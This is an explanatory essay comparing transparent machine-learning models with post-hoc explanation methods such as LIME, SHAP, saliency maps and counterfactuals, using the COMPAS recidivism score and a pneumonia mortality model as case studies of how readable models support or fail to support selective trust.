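# Transparent models versus post-hoc explanations as grounds for trusting AI

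## What are transparent models and post-hoc explanations?

Courts, banks and hospitals use statistical models to predict re-arrest, loan default and heart attacks. People who act on these predictions often want to know how the model produced them, and there are two broad ways to find out. One is to use a transparent model, whose workings people can read and follow. The other is to take a finished black box, a model whose workings are secret or too complicated for people to follow, and apply a separate method to it. This method produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model that plays no part in the model's computation.

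Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sets one model of each kind side by side. Both predict whether police will arrest someone again within about two years. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced the transparent one, and this is all of it:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
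2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The black box is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, it uses more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it does not publish the formula. The two models make errors at similar rates on records from Broward County, Florida. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) split those records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. Rule lists almost identical to the one above (the age bands differ slightly) were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of re-arrest.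 Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to the next, so the half-point gap means little. Neither model is very accurate, and both wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than white ones.

COMPAS is opaque because its maker, Equivant, keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company released it. The figure of 130 is also in dispute. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant replies that most of the 137 items in its questionnaire record a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. A 2018 news story in the AI Incident Database reports that the company counts only six actual inputs. If Equivant is right, the two models differ much less in size than Rudin's comparison suggests. But anyone can count the inputs of the rule list, while outsiders have to take Equivant's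 word for those of COMPAS. Publishing a model would remove this kind of opacity, but it would do little to make a neural network with millions of parameters understandable, and most post-hoc methods exist for models of that sort.

### What it takes to read a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses of "transparent". Simulatability, the strictest, means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

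A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Mathematicians understand well how linear models train, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs. If those inputs are elaborate combinations of raw data, the weights also mean nothing to a reader. Lipton concludes that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even weights that look easy to interpret can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

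A widely cited survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats Lipton's three senses of transparency as nested levels, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too tidy, because a person can easily simulate a three-line rule list over anonymous codes without knowing what the codes mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's senses to sort its candidate models, and describes the class of readable models as "far from homogeneous".

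The CORELS list does well on all three counts. Anyone can apply it in seconds, and age, sex and prior offences are familiar terms. Its training procedure is also unusually well understood. CORELS looks for the list that minimises its error rate on the training cases plus a penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set the penalty at 0.005, so an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least half a percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the algorithm calculates the best score that any completion of each unfinished list could reach, and discards all the completions if that score cannot beat the best list found so far. It stops once it has examined or ruled out every candidate, and certifies that the best list found is optimal.

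That certificate is a guarantee, meaning a statement about a model that holds for every case in a stated range, under stated assumptions. Here, it means that no rule list that can be built from a fixed set of conditions has a lower penalised error on the training data than this one. It does not establish how often the list will be right about new defendants.

### How the main post-hoc methods work

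*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that explains one prediction at a time with a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the black box's outputs. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the black box on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Such a method can expose a fault that an accuracy score does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts held back from training. LIME's output showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22%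 of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a feature attribution: it gives each input a number for its share in an output. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose that the inputs become known one at a time, and record how much the model's expected output moves when input *j* joins. The Shapley value of *j* is the average of that movement over every possible order of arrival:

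$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the set of all *d* inputs, *J* ranges over the subsets of *D* that leave out *j*, and *v(J)* is the model's average output when only the inputs in *J* are known. A hypothetical model predicts risk from age and prior offences. Its average prediction is 0.3, which rises to 0.4 if only age is known, 0.5 if only prior offences are known, and 0.8 if both are known. Age adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.2. Prior offences add 0.2 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second, so their share is 0.3. The shares sum to 0.5, the difference between the prediction of 0.8 and the average of 0.3.

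Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive form meets all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when its contribution grows. The proof does not specify how to average over the unknown inputs. Lundberg and Lee define *v* by averaging over the values those inputs take in cases that share the known values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses another common version, which averages over the values they take in all cases, regardless of the known values. When inputs are correlated, as age and criminal record are, the two versions can give different numbers for the same prediction.

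Saliency maps do a similar job for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the score a network gives to a class, such as "dog", and compute its derivative with respect to every pixel. The pixels where a tiny change would move the score most have the largest derivatives and appear bright. In effect, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation that is accurate only for images very close to the original. Raw maps tend to be noisy, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also teaches a variant, Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser heatmap from one of the network's inner layers.

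A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Finding such an explanation requires searching over altered inputs but not knowing how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires the model's internal logic.

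### Matching outputs and matching workings

Researchers evaluate an explanation of this kind by its fidelity and its faithfulness. Fidelity is how often the explanation's predictions match the model's outputs, which anyone who can run both can measure. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what the model computes. Rudin illustrates the difference with ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. In the available data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses race. The surrogate would then have high fidelity but be wrong about how COMPAS computes its scores.

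The two camps agree about simple models. Lundberg and Lee, whose method is among the most popular post-hoc tools, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Rudin also argues that any explanation that differs from its model must be wrong somewhere. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the milder criticism that post-hoc methods rely on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation.

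Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against asking people to judge it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can report plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation seems to them, but a convincing explanation may be false. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem, with conclusions that can change depending on the task and the model.

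### Where the boundary lies

The line between transparent models and post-hoc explanations is less clear than the definitions suggest. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, criticize the term "ante-hoc", a common label for models that are interpretable from the start. Some authors use it for models built to obey constraints from their field, such as a requirement that predicted risk only rise with age. Others use it for models that are open to inspection. Both uses assume an observer who can understand what the model shows, but authors seldom specify who that observer is.

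A very large decision tree illustrates the difficulty. Every branch can be inspected, but nobody can take in the whole tree. A program can make it usable again by extracting the few branches relevant to one case. The output looks post-hoc because someone runs the program separately afterwards, but it is an exact description of part of the tree. Similarly, a separate algorithm finds a counterfactual, which accurately describes how the model treats one other input but leaves out most of the model's behaviour. Sokol and Vogt suggest asking whether an explanation's information comes from the model's own structure and inputs or from a second model, such as a surrogate. That test is more useful than asking when somebody produced the explanation, and it separates the extracted branches from LIME weights, which come from a surrogate.

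Readable models also need some explaining. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, notes that someone still has to communicate a readable model's relevant result to the person who needs it. People can also misread these models. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users who looked at a decision tree tended to assume that the top feature was the most important, which is not always true. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the component of a language network that weights the words of its input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

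*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test of explainability to replace "we know it when we see it". The test represents a model as a network of operations and divides it into parts. Each part needs an explanation in plain terms of what it does, with evidence that the explanation is correct, and so does each point where parts combine. A model passes if the explanations cover all the parts and all the combinations, up to the model as a whole. The paper presents the test as a sufficient condition only, so a model that fails may still be explainable in some other way.

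Whether a model qualifies as transparent depends mostly on the demand about combinations. In a regression with five inputs, each weight has a meaning and the five effects add up, which a person can grasp. In a regression with 10,000 inputs, each weight still has a meaning, but "all 10,000 effects add up" doesn't help anyone understand the model, so it most likely fails unless its inputs fall into meaningful groups. A densely connected neural network fails at a smaller size because its structure doesn't divide it into distinct parts. Even a toy network with 336 connections has about 10^101 possible sets of connections to search for meaningful pieces. Merry and colleagues show that PREDICT, a heart-risk model used by about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand, does qualify. They give one explanation for each of its 12 predictors, four for clinically sensible groups of predictors,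 and one for the whole model.

This is better than declaring whole families of models interpretable by convention, since it requires an explanation and evidence for each model. But it still depends on the observer, because a statement counts as an explanation only if its audience understands it, and evidence counts only if the audience accepts it. Merry and colleagues wrote the PREDICT explanation for academics with computational training, and they count their paper's readers among the explanation's verifiers. A family doctor might find the same model opaque. Transparency is better understood as a relation between a model and the people who must judge it, so a claim that a model is transparent is incomplete unless it specifies who those people are.

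### What a guarantee might be about

Readable internals may give assurances that explanations added later cannot, depending on what is being assured. The assurance might be that the explanation matches the model, that the model behaves well, or that the person using the model makes good decisions. People arguing either side often shift from one of these claims to another.

The CORELS list is its own explanation, so the explanation matches the model completely. Its predictions are still wrong for about one person in three. Merry and colleagues point out more generally that a model can have a full and verified explanation and still be entirely wrong about the world.

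Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model enough to deploy it from trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. A judge deciding a defendant's case faces the second problem. The judge needs selective trust, which means relying on the model's output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The nearest established term is "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, explains this as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A judge who always followed the rule list would be right about two-thirds of the time. To do better, the judge would have to recognise at least some of the wrong predictions and let the others stand. How often people agree with a model cannot show whether they have this ability, because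 someone who accepts every prediction always agrees, even when the model is wrong.

An explanation can improve people's decisions even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights always misrepresent the model. An experiment in which explanations help people therefore cannot establish that the explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation, even one as short as three rules, also does not show by itself that a judge who reads it will identify the defendants the model gets wrong.

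## How would reading a model tell someone when to trust it?

People who favour transparent models usually want more from them than an accurate description. They expect a judge or doctor who can read a model to make better use of it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A transparent model is the computation itself, so its reader loses nothing that a separate description might omit or get wrong.
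2. The reader can therefore see which inputs the model uses, which it leaves out, and where it conflicts with what people in the field know.
3. An omission or conflict that affects the case at hand is a reason to overrule the output. If there is none, the reader has some reason to accept it.
4. So a transparent model makes selective trust possible.

Readable models make it possible for people to trust selectively, but don't guarantee that they will. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may equally lead people to distrust them.

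Each step depends on conditions that often fail. A reader misses nothing only if they can follow the whole model, and Rudin says a person can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. They can see what the model uses only if its inputs mean something to them, and a single pixel of an X-ray does not. They must know the field to notice a conflict, and they must also be right about the conflict for overruling the model to help.

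The argument matters most when people cannot check the output directly. Rudin and colleagues think that software that outlines the heart's chambers on a scan probably does not need to be readable, because a doctor can look at the outline and correct it. But nobody at a bail hearing can yet check a prediction of re-arrest.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known example supporting the argument comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a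 higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The project also tried a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked the doctors about the rule, they thought it probably reflected a real pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

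The rule correctly described past patients, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission because their low risk resulted from the treatment they had received. New patients predicted to be at low risk would not have received that treatment.

The project decided against using the neural networks on patients because the researchers worried that the networks had learned other patterns like the asthma one that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers knew of several ways to correct for asthma itself, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They chose logistic regression for the planned trial instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

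Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives a patient's points for one input, such as age or temperature. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of inputs, and readers can view it as a heatmap. The model has 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and it sums the points to make a prediction. A patient with a total of −2.2 has a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises the total to −1.2 and the risk to about 23%.

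Fifty-six terms are far more than seven, but because the model adds them together, a doctor can study one term's graph at a time and know that its contribution doesn't depend on the other 55, apart from the few pairs shown separately. The model was also slightly more accurate than the other methods in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method.

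The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana later said the same of heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns too. If they are right, the fear of undiscovered patterns was justified.

Caruana and his colleagues propose editing the model either by setting the asthma term to zero or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either edit leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Deleting asthma from the data before training is less reliable, because other inputs correlated with asthma can take over part of its effect. Caruana argues for keeping inputs like asthma so that people can see their effect and correct it.

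The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because a readable model trained on the same data had learned it. They could have tested this by running the network on the same patients with and without asthma, but they needed to see the rule first to know what to test. The additive model shows how each input affects its predictions, so people can find patterns they would not have thought to test for in a black box.

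The case comes close to establishing selective trust. Caruana and colleagues describe developers repairing a model before anyone uses it, whereas a judge or doctor has to decide about one person at a time. Still, a doctor with the unedited model could apply the same knowledge to each patient, ignoring a low score for someone with asthma and accepting it for someone with none of the suspect conditions.

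The data contain few asthmatics who went without prompt care, so they cannot show how high the risk would be for such a patient. The doctor redrawing the curve would have to estimate the size of the correction from some other source.

Experts can also be wrong about whether a factor raises or lowers risk. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment for other differences, patients with stable asthma died within 28 days at about two-thirds the rate of those without asthma. The result may not apply to pneumonia, and unmeasured differences in care or health could explain it. But all of these patients were already critically ill, so early admission to intensive care is a less obvious explanation than it was for the pneumonia data. A reader who immediately rejects "asthma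 lowers risk" as absurd may be making a mistake.

The pneumonia paper also describes a larger readable model, which has more than 4,000 terms and predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Rather than go through every term, Caruana and colleagues look at three patients and the six terms that raise each one's risk the most. They concede that six terms cannot fully explain a patient's predicted risk. This kind of reading can help a doctor with an individual patient, but it is much less likely to uncover another problem like the asthma one, because a misleading term might never rank near the top for any patient someone examines.

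### Information the model leaves out

A reader can also learn what a model ignores. The CORELS list uses only age, sex and prior offences, so a judge who reads it can see that it ignores the current charge. COMPAS leaves out the current charge too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences and received a COMPAS score of 1, the lowest of ten. A judge who knows about the omission can consider the kidnapping separately, rather than give it too little weight by assuming that the score already reflects it.

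A list of inputs is enough to reveal an omission, though, and a company can publish one without publishing its formula. The formula matters when a judge has to decide how much to adjust the estimate. Suppose a defendant has just found steady work. If the score already counts employment, a judge who lowers the estimate again is counting the job twice. COMPAS includes 12 questions on work and education, and outsiders do not know how the answers affect the score. With a published points system, the judge could look up how much having a job changes the score.

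A judge who reads a published formula can see which factors it omits, but has to find out elsewhere how much weight they deserve. The maker of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, said the current charge does not help predict future violence. If that is correct, a judge who raises the estimated risk because of the charge makes the prediction worse, although the seriousness of the charge may matter to the decision for other reasons.

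### Errors in the inputs

Rudin also argues from typing errors. If clerks get 1% of fields wrong, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* fields is $1-0.99^n$. That is 73% for 130 fields and 3% for the three fields of the CORELS list.

Both numbers in this calculation are open to question. The 1% is an assumption, which can be compared with measured rates from medical studies. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled papers published between 1978 and 2008. They found errors in 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data, 0.14% when two people did so independently, and 6.57% when staff had to extract the information from medical records. Court staff who compile a criminal history from old files may be doing something closer to extraction than to typing.

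Equivant also disputes the figure of 130. According to the documentation that Rudin, Wang and Coker describe, each of the two recidivism scores uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages, 28 fields in all. The table gives the chance of at least one error for each combination.

| Error rate per field | 3 fields | 28 fields | 130 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (two people type) | 0.4% | 4% | 17% |
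| 0.29% (one person types) | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |
| 1% (Rudin's assumption) | 3% | 25% | 73% |
| 6.57% (extraction from records) | 18% | 85% | over 99.9% |

The shorter form is much safer at every error rate, so Rudin's point still holds after the changes. Strictly speaking, it favours having few inputs, and a secret formula with three inputs would have the same advantage. Errors also do more damage in a short model. One wrong answer among 28 may barely change a score, but a wrong count of prior offences can reverse the CORELS prediction. Rudin, Wang and Coker report such a case from California, where officials used a very simple scoring system. Someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was, the court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

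A readable model helps people catch an error and prove that it mattered. After Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole, he noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could point to the wrong answer, but he could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. With a published formula, he could have worked out the correct score himself.

### The human window

The idea that people need to follow a machine's reasoning to control it is decades old. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) begin their case for it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators could not work out what was wrong. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' confused responses had turned a minor fault into a serious accident.

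Their other main example is a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. It played endings with king and rook against king and queen, which the side with the queen should nearly always win. Thompson had computed the best move in each of about four million positions and stored them in a table. Two International Masters took the queen's side and repeatedly failed to win. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which chess players learn never to do. Thompson could give no reason for a move except that it was in the table, and the program could provide no other explanation.

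Michie and Johnston describe two kinds of program that can baffle people who inspect them. A look-up table gives answers without reasons. A program that searches ahead can print every step of its calculation, but no one can follow a search through a million positions. Michie and Johnston call the range between these extremes the "human window", where a program uses about as much memory and calculation as a person could. They want the decisions of any socially responsible system to be "not only scrutable but refutable", and they accept that such systems will sometimes perform worse.

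Expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, came closest to this ideal. Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* defines one as a "knowledge-based source of advice and explanation", so a program without explanations would not count. Mycin, a medical expert system, could show a doctor how it had reached a conclusion. Michie and Johnston contrast Mycin with a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain but offered no explanations. That program could have saved lives, but doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors.

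Michie and Johnston also anticipated an objection to post-hoc explanation. They write that adding a friendly interface to a system that works in an alien way is like handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. A better telescope would not help, because the curvature of the earth blocks the view.

The chess example is also a problem for their own position. A supervisor who could overrule the program whenever it broke a basic rule of chess would have stepped in when the king and rook separated, and the program would have lost sooner. Conflict with expert knowledge was a good reason to overrule the pneumonia model's prediction but would have been a bad reason to overrule Thompson's table, even though the two conflicts look the same on the surface.

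The pneumonia researchers could investigate their rule because it was a specific claim in medical terms. They could take it to doctors, who suggested how the data might have produced it. Thompson's table, by contrast, contained no general claim that a chess master could examine. A readable model gives experts something definite to investigate before they decide whether they or the model is wrong, which is probably the strongest point in favour of the human window.

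### Inherently safe design

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) restates the case in terms of safety engineering. It defines safety as reducing both risk, meaning harms with known probabilities, and uncertainty, meaning harms with unknown probabilities. Engineers have four broad strategies: removing a hazard from the design, building in a safety margin, making the system fail safely, and adding procedures such as audits and training. The first is called inherently safe design. An example is building an airship without hydrogen, rather than using hydrogen and adding equipment to prevent ignition.

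In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern in the training data that will not hold when people use the model. Varshney classes readable models as inherently safe design because people can find and remove such patterns. Varshney and Alemzadeh add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) that explaining a black box afterwards does not qualify, since "the interpretation is not the decision rule that is actually used". Someone who uses an inaccurate explanation to repair a model may leave the real fault in place.

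The comparison with the airship makes readable models look somewhat safer than they are. Taking out the hydrogen removes the danger whether or not anyone is paying attention. The additive pneumonia model was readable from the start, but it still gave asthmatics a low risk. It would have become safer only when a person noticed the asthma term and changed it. Until then, readability only lets people inspect the model, and inspection is a procedure, like an audit. Varshney and Alemzadeh's distinction still matters, because someone inspecting a readable model is looking at the part that makes the predictions.

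Varshney and Alemzadeh's account of safe failure includes a way to trust a model selectively without reading it. The model can decline to predict when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. However, confidence usually depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between two predictions. That distance means very little for a patient unlike any in the training data, so the model may be confident where it has no evidence. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that people always examine such cases themselves.

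### Readable and wrong

A readable model can still be wrong about the world. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs as causes, since the curves reflect correlations. In their model, the predicted risk of death from pneumonia jumps at about age 67. Retirement or a change of health insurance might explain the jump, or it might be an accident of the sample. The graph shows exactly how the model uses a patient's age to predict risk, but not whether the prediction is correct.

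Whether to trust a readable term can depend on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast more accurate, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it.

Readers are also likely to miss errors that fit what they already believe. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. They would probably have accepted a false pattern that matched their beliefs, and it might even have made them more confident in the model.

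Other errors cannot be found by reading the model. The CORELS list predicts re-arrest for everyone with more than three prior offences. A judge needs information the list does not use to tell which of those predictions are wrong.

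## Why are post-hoc explanation methods called ad hoc?

Critics call post-hoc explanation methods ad hoc because each method has settings that neither the model nor the question "why this prediction?" determines, such as what to compare the case with or how far from it to look. Two analysts can therefore use the same method to explain a black box's prediction and get different answers without either making a mistake, whereas everyone who reads the CORELS list sees the same rules. Sarpong and Commey (2026) accept the critics' premise in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

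An arbitrary setting would do little harm if the answer barely depended on it, but often the answer depends on it a great deal.

### Choosing a baseline

A model that multiplies two inputs, $f=x_1x_2$, outputs 6 when $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$. To compute Shapley values, an analyst has to decide what the model would output if an input were unknown. The simplest way is to replace the unknown input with a fixed reference value. The set of reference values is called the baseline.

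With the baseline (0, 0), knowing only one of the inputs leaves the product at 0. Whichever input arrives first adds nothing and whichever arrives second adds 6, so each gets an average of 3. Now change the baseline to (1, 0). If $x_1$ arrives first, the output is 2 × 0 = 0, so $x_1$ adds nothing and $x_2$ then adds 6. If $x_2$ arrives first, the output is 1 × 3 = 3, so each input adds 3. The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$. Two more baselines give two more answers:

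| Baseline | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | −1.5 | 7.5 |

The model, the case and the output of 6 are the same in every row, and the shares always add up to 6. Yet either input can come out as more important, depending on the baseline. With the last baseline, $x_1$ appears to lower the output because an $x_1$ of 2 gives a smaller product than an $x_1$ of 3. Each answer is correct for its own baseline.

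The baseline matters this much because the inputs interact. If the model added its inputs, moving the reference value of $x_1$ from 0 to 1 would lower the share of $x_1$ by 1 and leave the share of $x_2$ unchanged. Because the model multiplies them instead, the same move raises the share of $x_2$ from 3 to 4.5.

Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, also needs a baseline. Its inventors wanted to fix a weakness of plain gradients, which can miss an input that matters. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1-e^{-5x}$, which climbs from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but is almost flat by the end, with a slope of 0.034. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the case $x$:

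$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the product model, this formula gives the same numbers as the table. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers typically set the baseline to zero, which in many image formats means a black picture. The factor $(x_i-b_i)$ is then zero for every black pixel. Even if a network recognised a dog by its black nose, the nose would get no share.

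SHAP usually averages over many baselines, known as background data, so the analyst has to choose a set of cases rather than one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in unknown inputs. Some use zeros or averages, some draw values from the data, and one draws only from cases to which the model gave a particular output. No version did best on every standard measure of quality, so an analyst who picks a version by its score must first choose a measure. Filling in zeros scored best on how the model's confidence fell when the most important inputs were deleted, while drawing from cases with a particular output scored best on how confidence recovered when the most important inputs were put back.

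### Choosing a neighbourhood

LIME's main setting is the kernel width σ, which controls how quickly an altered copy loses influence as its distance *D* from the original grows. The weight is often $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$. A copy at distance 1.5 counts about 2% as much as an exact copy when σ is 0.75, and almost as much as an exact copy when σ is 100.

Suppose a model's predicted risk rises until age 40 and falls afterwards. For someone aged 38, an explanation fitted to a narrow neighbourhood gives age a positive weight, but one fitted to a neighbourhood wide enough to include 80-year-olds may give it a negative weight.

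In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used three widths to explain one prediction by a random forest trained on wine data. They found no stated reason for the software's default width of 0.75. A width of 100 ranked the inputs differently from the default. At 0.1 every weight was zero, because nearly all the influence belonged to the case itself and there was almost nothing else to fit the linear model to.

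Theory partly supports LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that if the black box is linear, the average weight LIME gives an input is proportional to the model's true slope for that input. They also proved that changing the neighbourhood width can make an important input disappear from the explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider neighbourhoods give explanations that are more stable but fit the black box less well.

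Counterfactual explanations also depend on a distance, because finding "the smallest change" requires a way to compare changes in different inputs. The applicant who earned £30,000 would have got the loan on £45,000. Suppose clearing £5,000 of debt would also have been enough. In pounds, the change in debt is smaller. But lenders might divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by £20,000 and debts by £4,000, the income change is 0.75 units and the debt change is 1.25, so the advice switches to earning more.

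This problem is milder than LIME's, because both statements about the loan are true of the model whichever distance measure is used. The choice of measure affects only which statement the applicant hears. Still, an applicant who could clear the debt but not raise their income would be worse off hearing only the statement about income.

### Inputs the model never saw

LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on invented cases, many of which could not exist. Swapping a defendant's age for someone else's can produce an 18-year-old with twenty years of convictions. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME can create people with two occupations, or none, if the data store each occupation in its own column. Models are not trained to give sensible outputs for such cases, but those outputs are still used to explain predictions about real people.

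Lundberg and Lee's own definition avoids impossible cases by filling in only values that fit the known inputs, but it can credit an input the model never uses. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, in a population where the two inputs are always equal and average zero. For a case where both are 2, filling in values without regard to the correlation gives $x_1$ a share of 2 and $x_2$ a share of 0. That describes the model correctly, but it requires running the model on the impossible case (2, 0). If the analyst respects the correlation, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so each input gets a share of 1 even though the model ignores $x_2$.

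Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) favour respecting correlations, because they think the alternative emphasises the model's formula too much and the statistics of the data too little. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues object that the resulting shares reflect correlations in the data more than the behaviour of the model. This objection seems decisive for a court that wants to know whether a risk score uses race, because a version that respects correlations could give race a share even if the score never uses it, much as ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS may have done.

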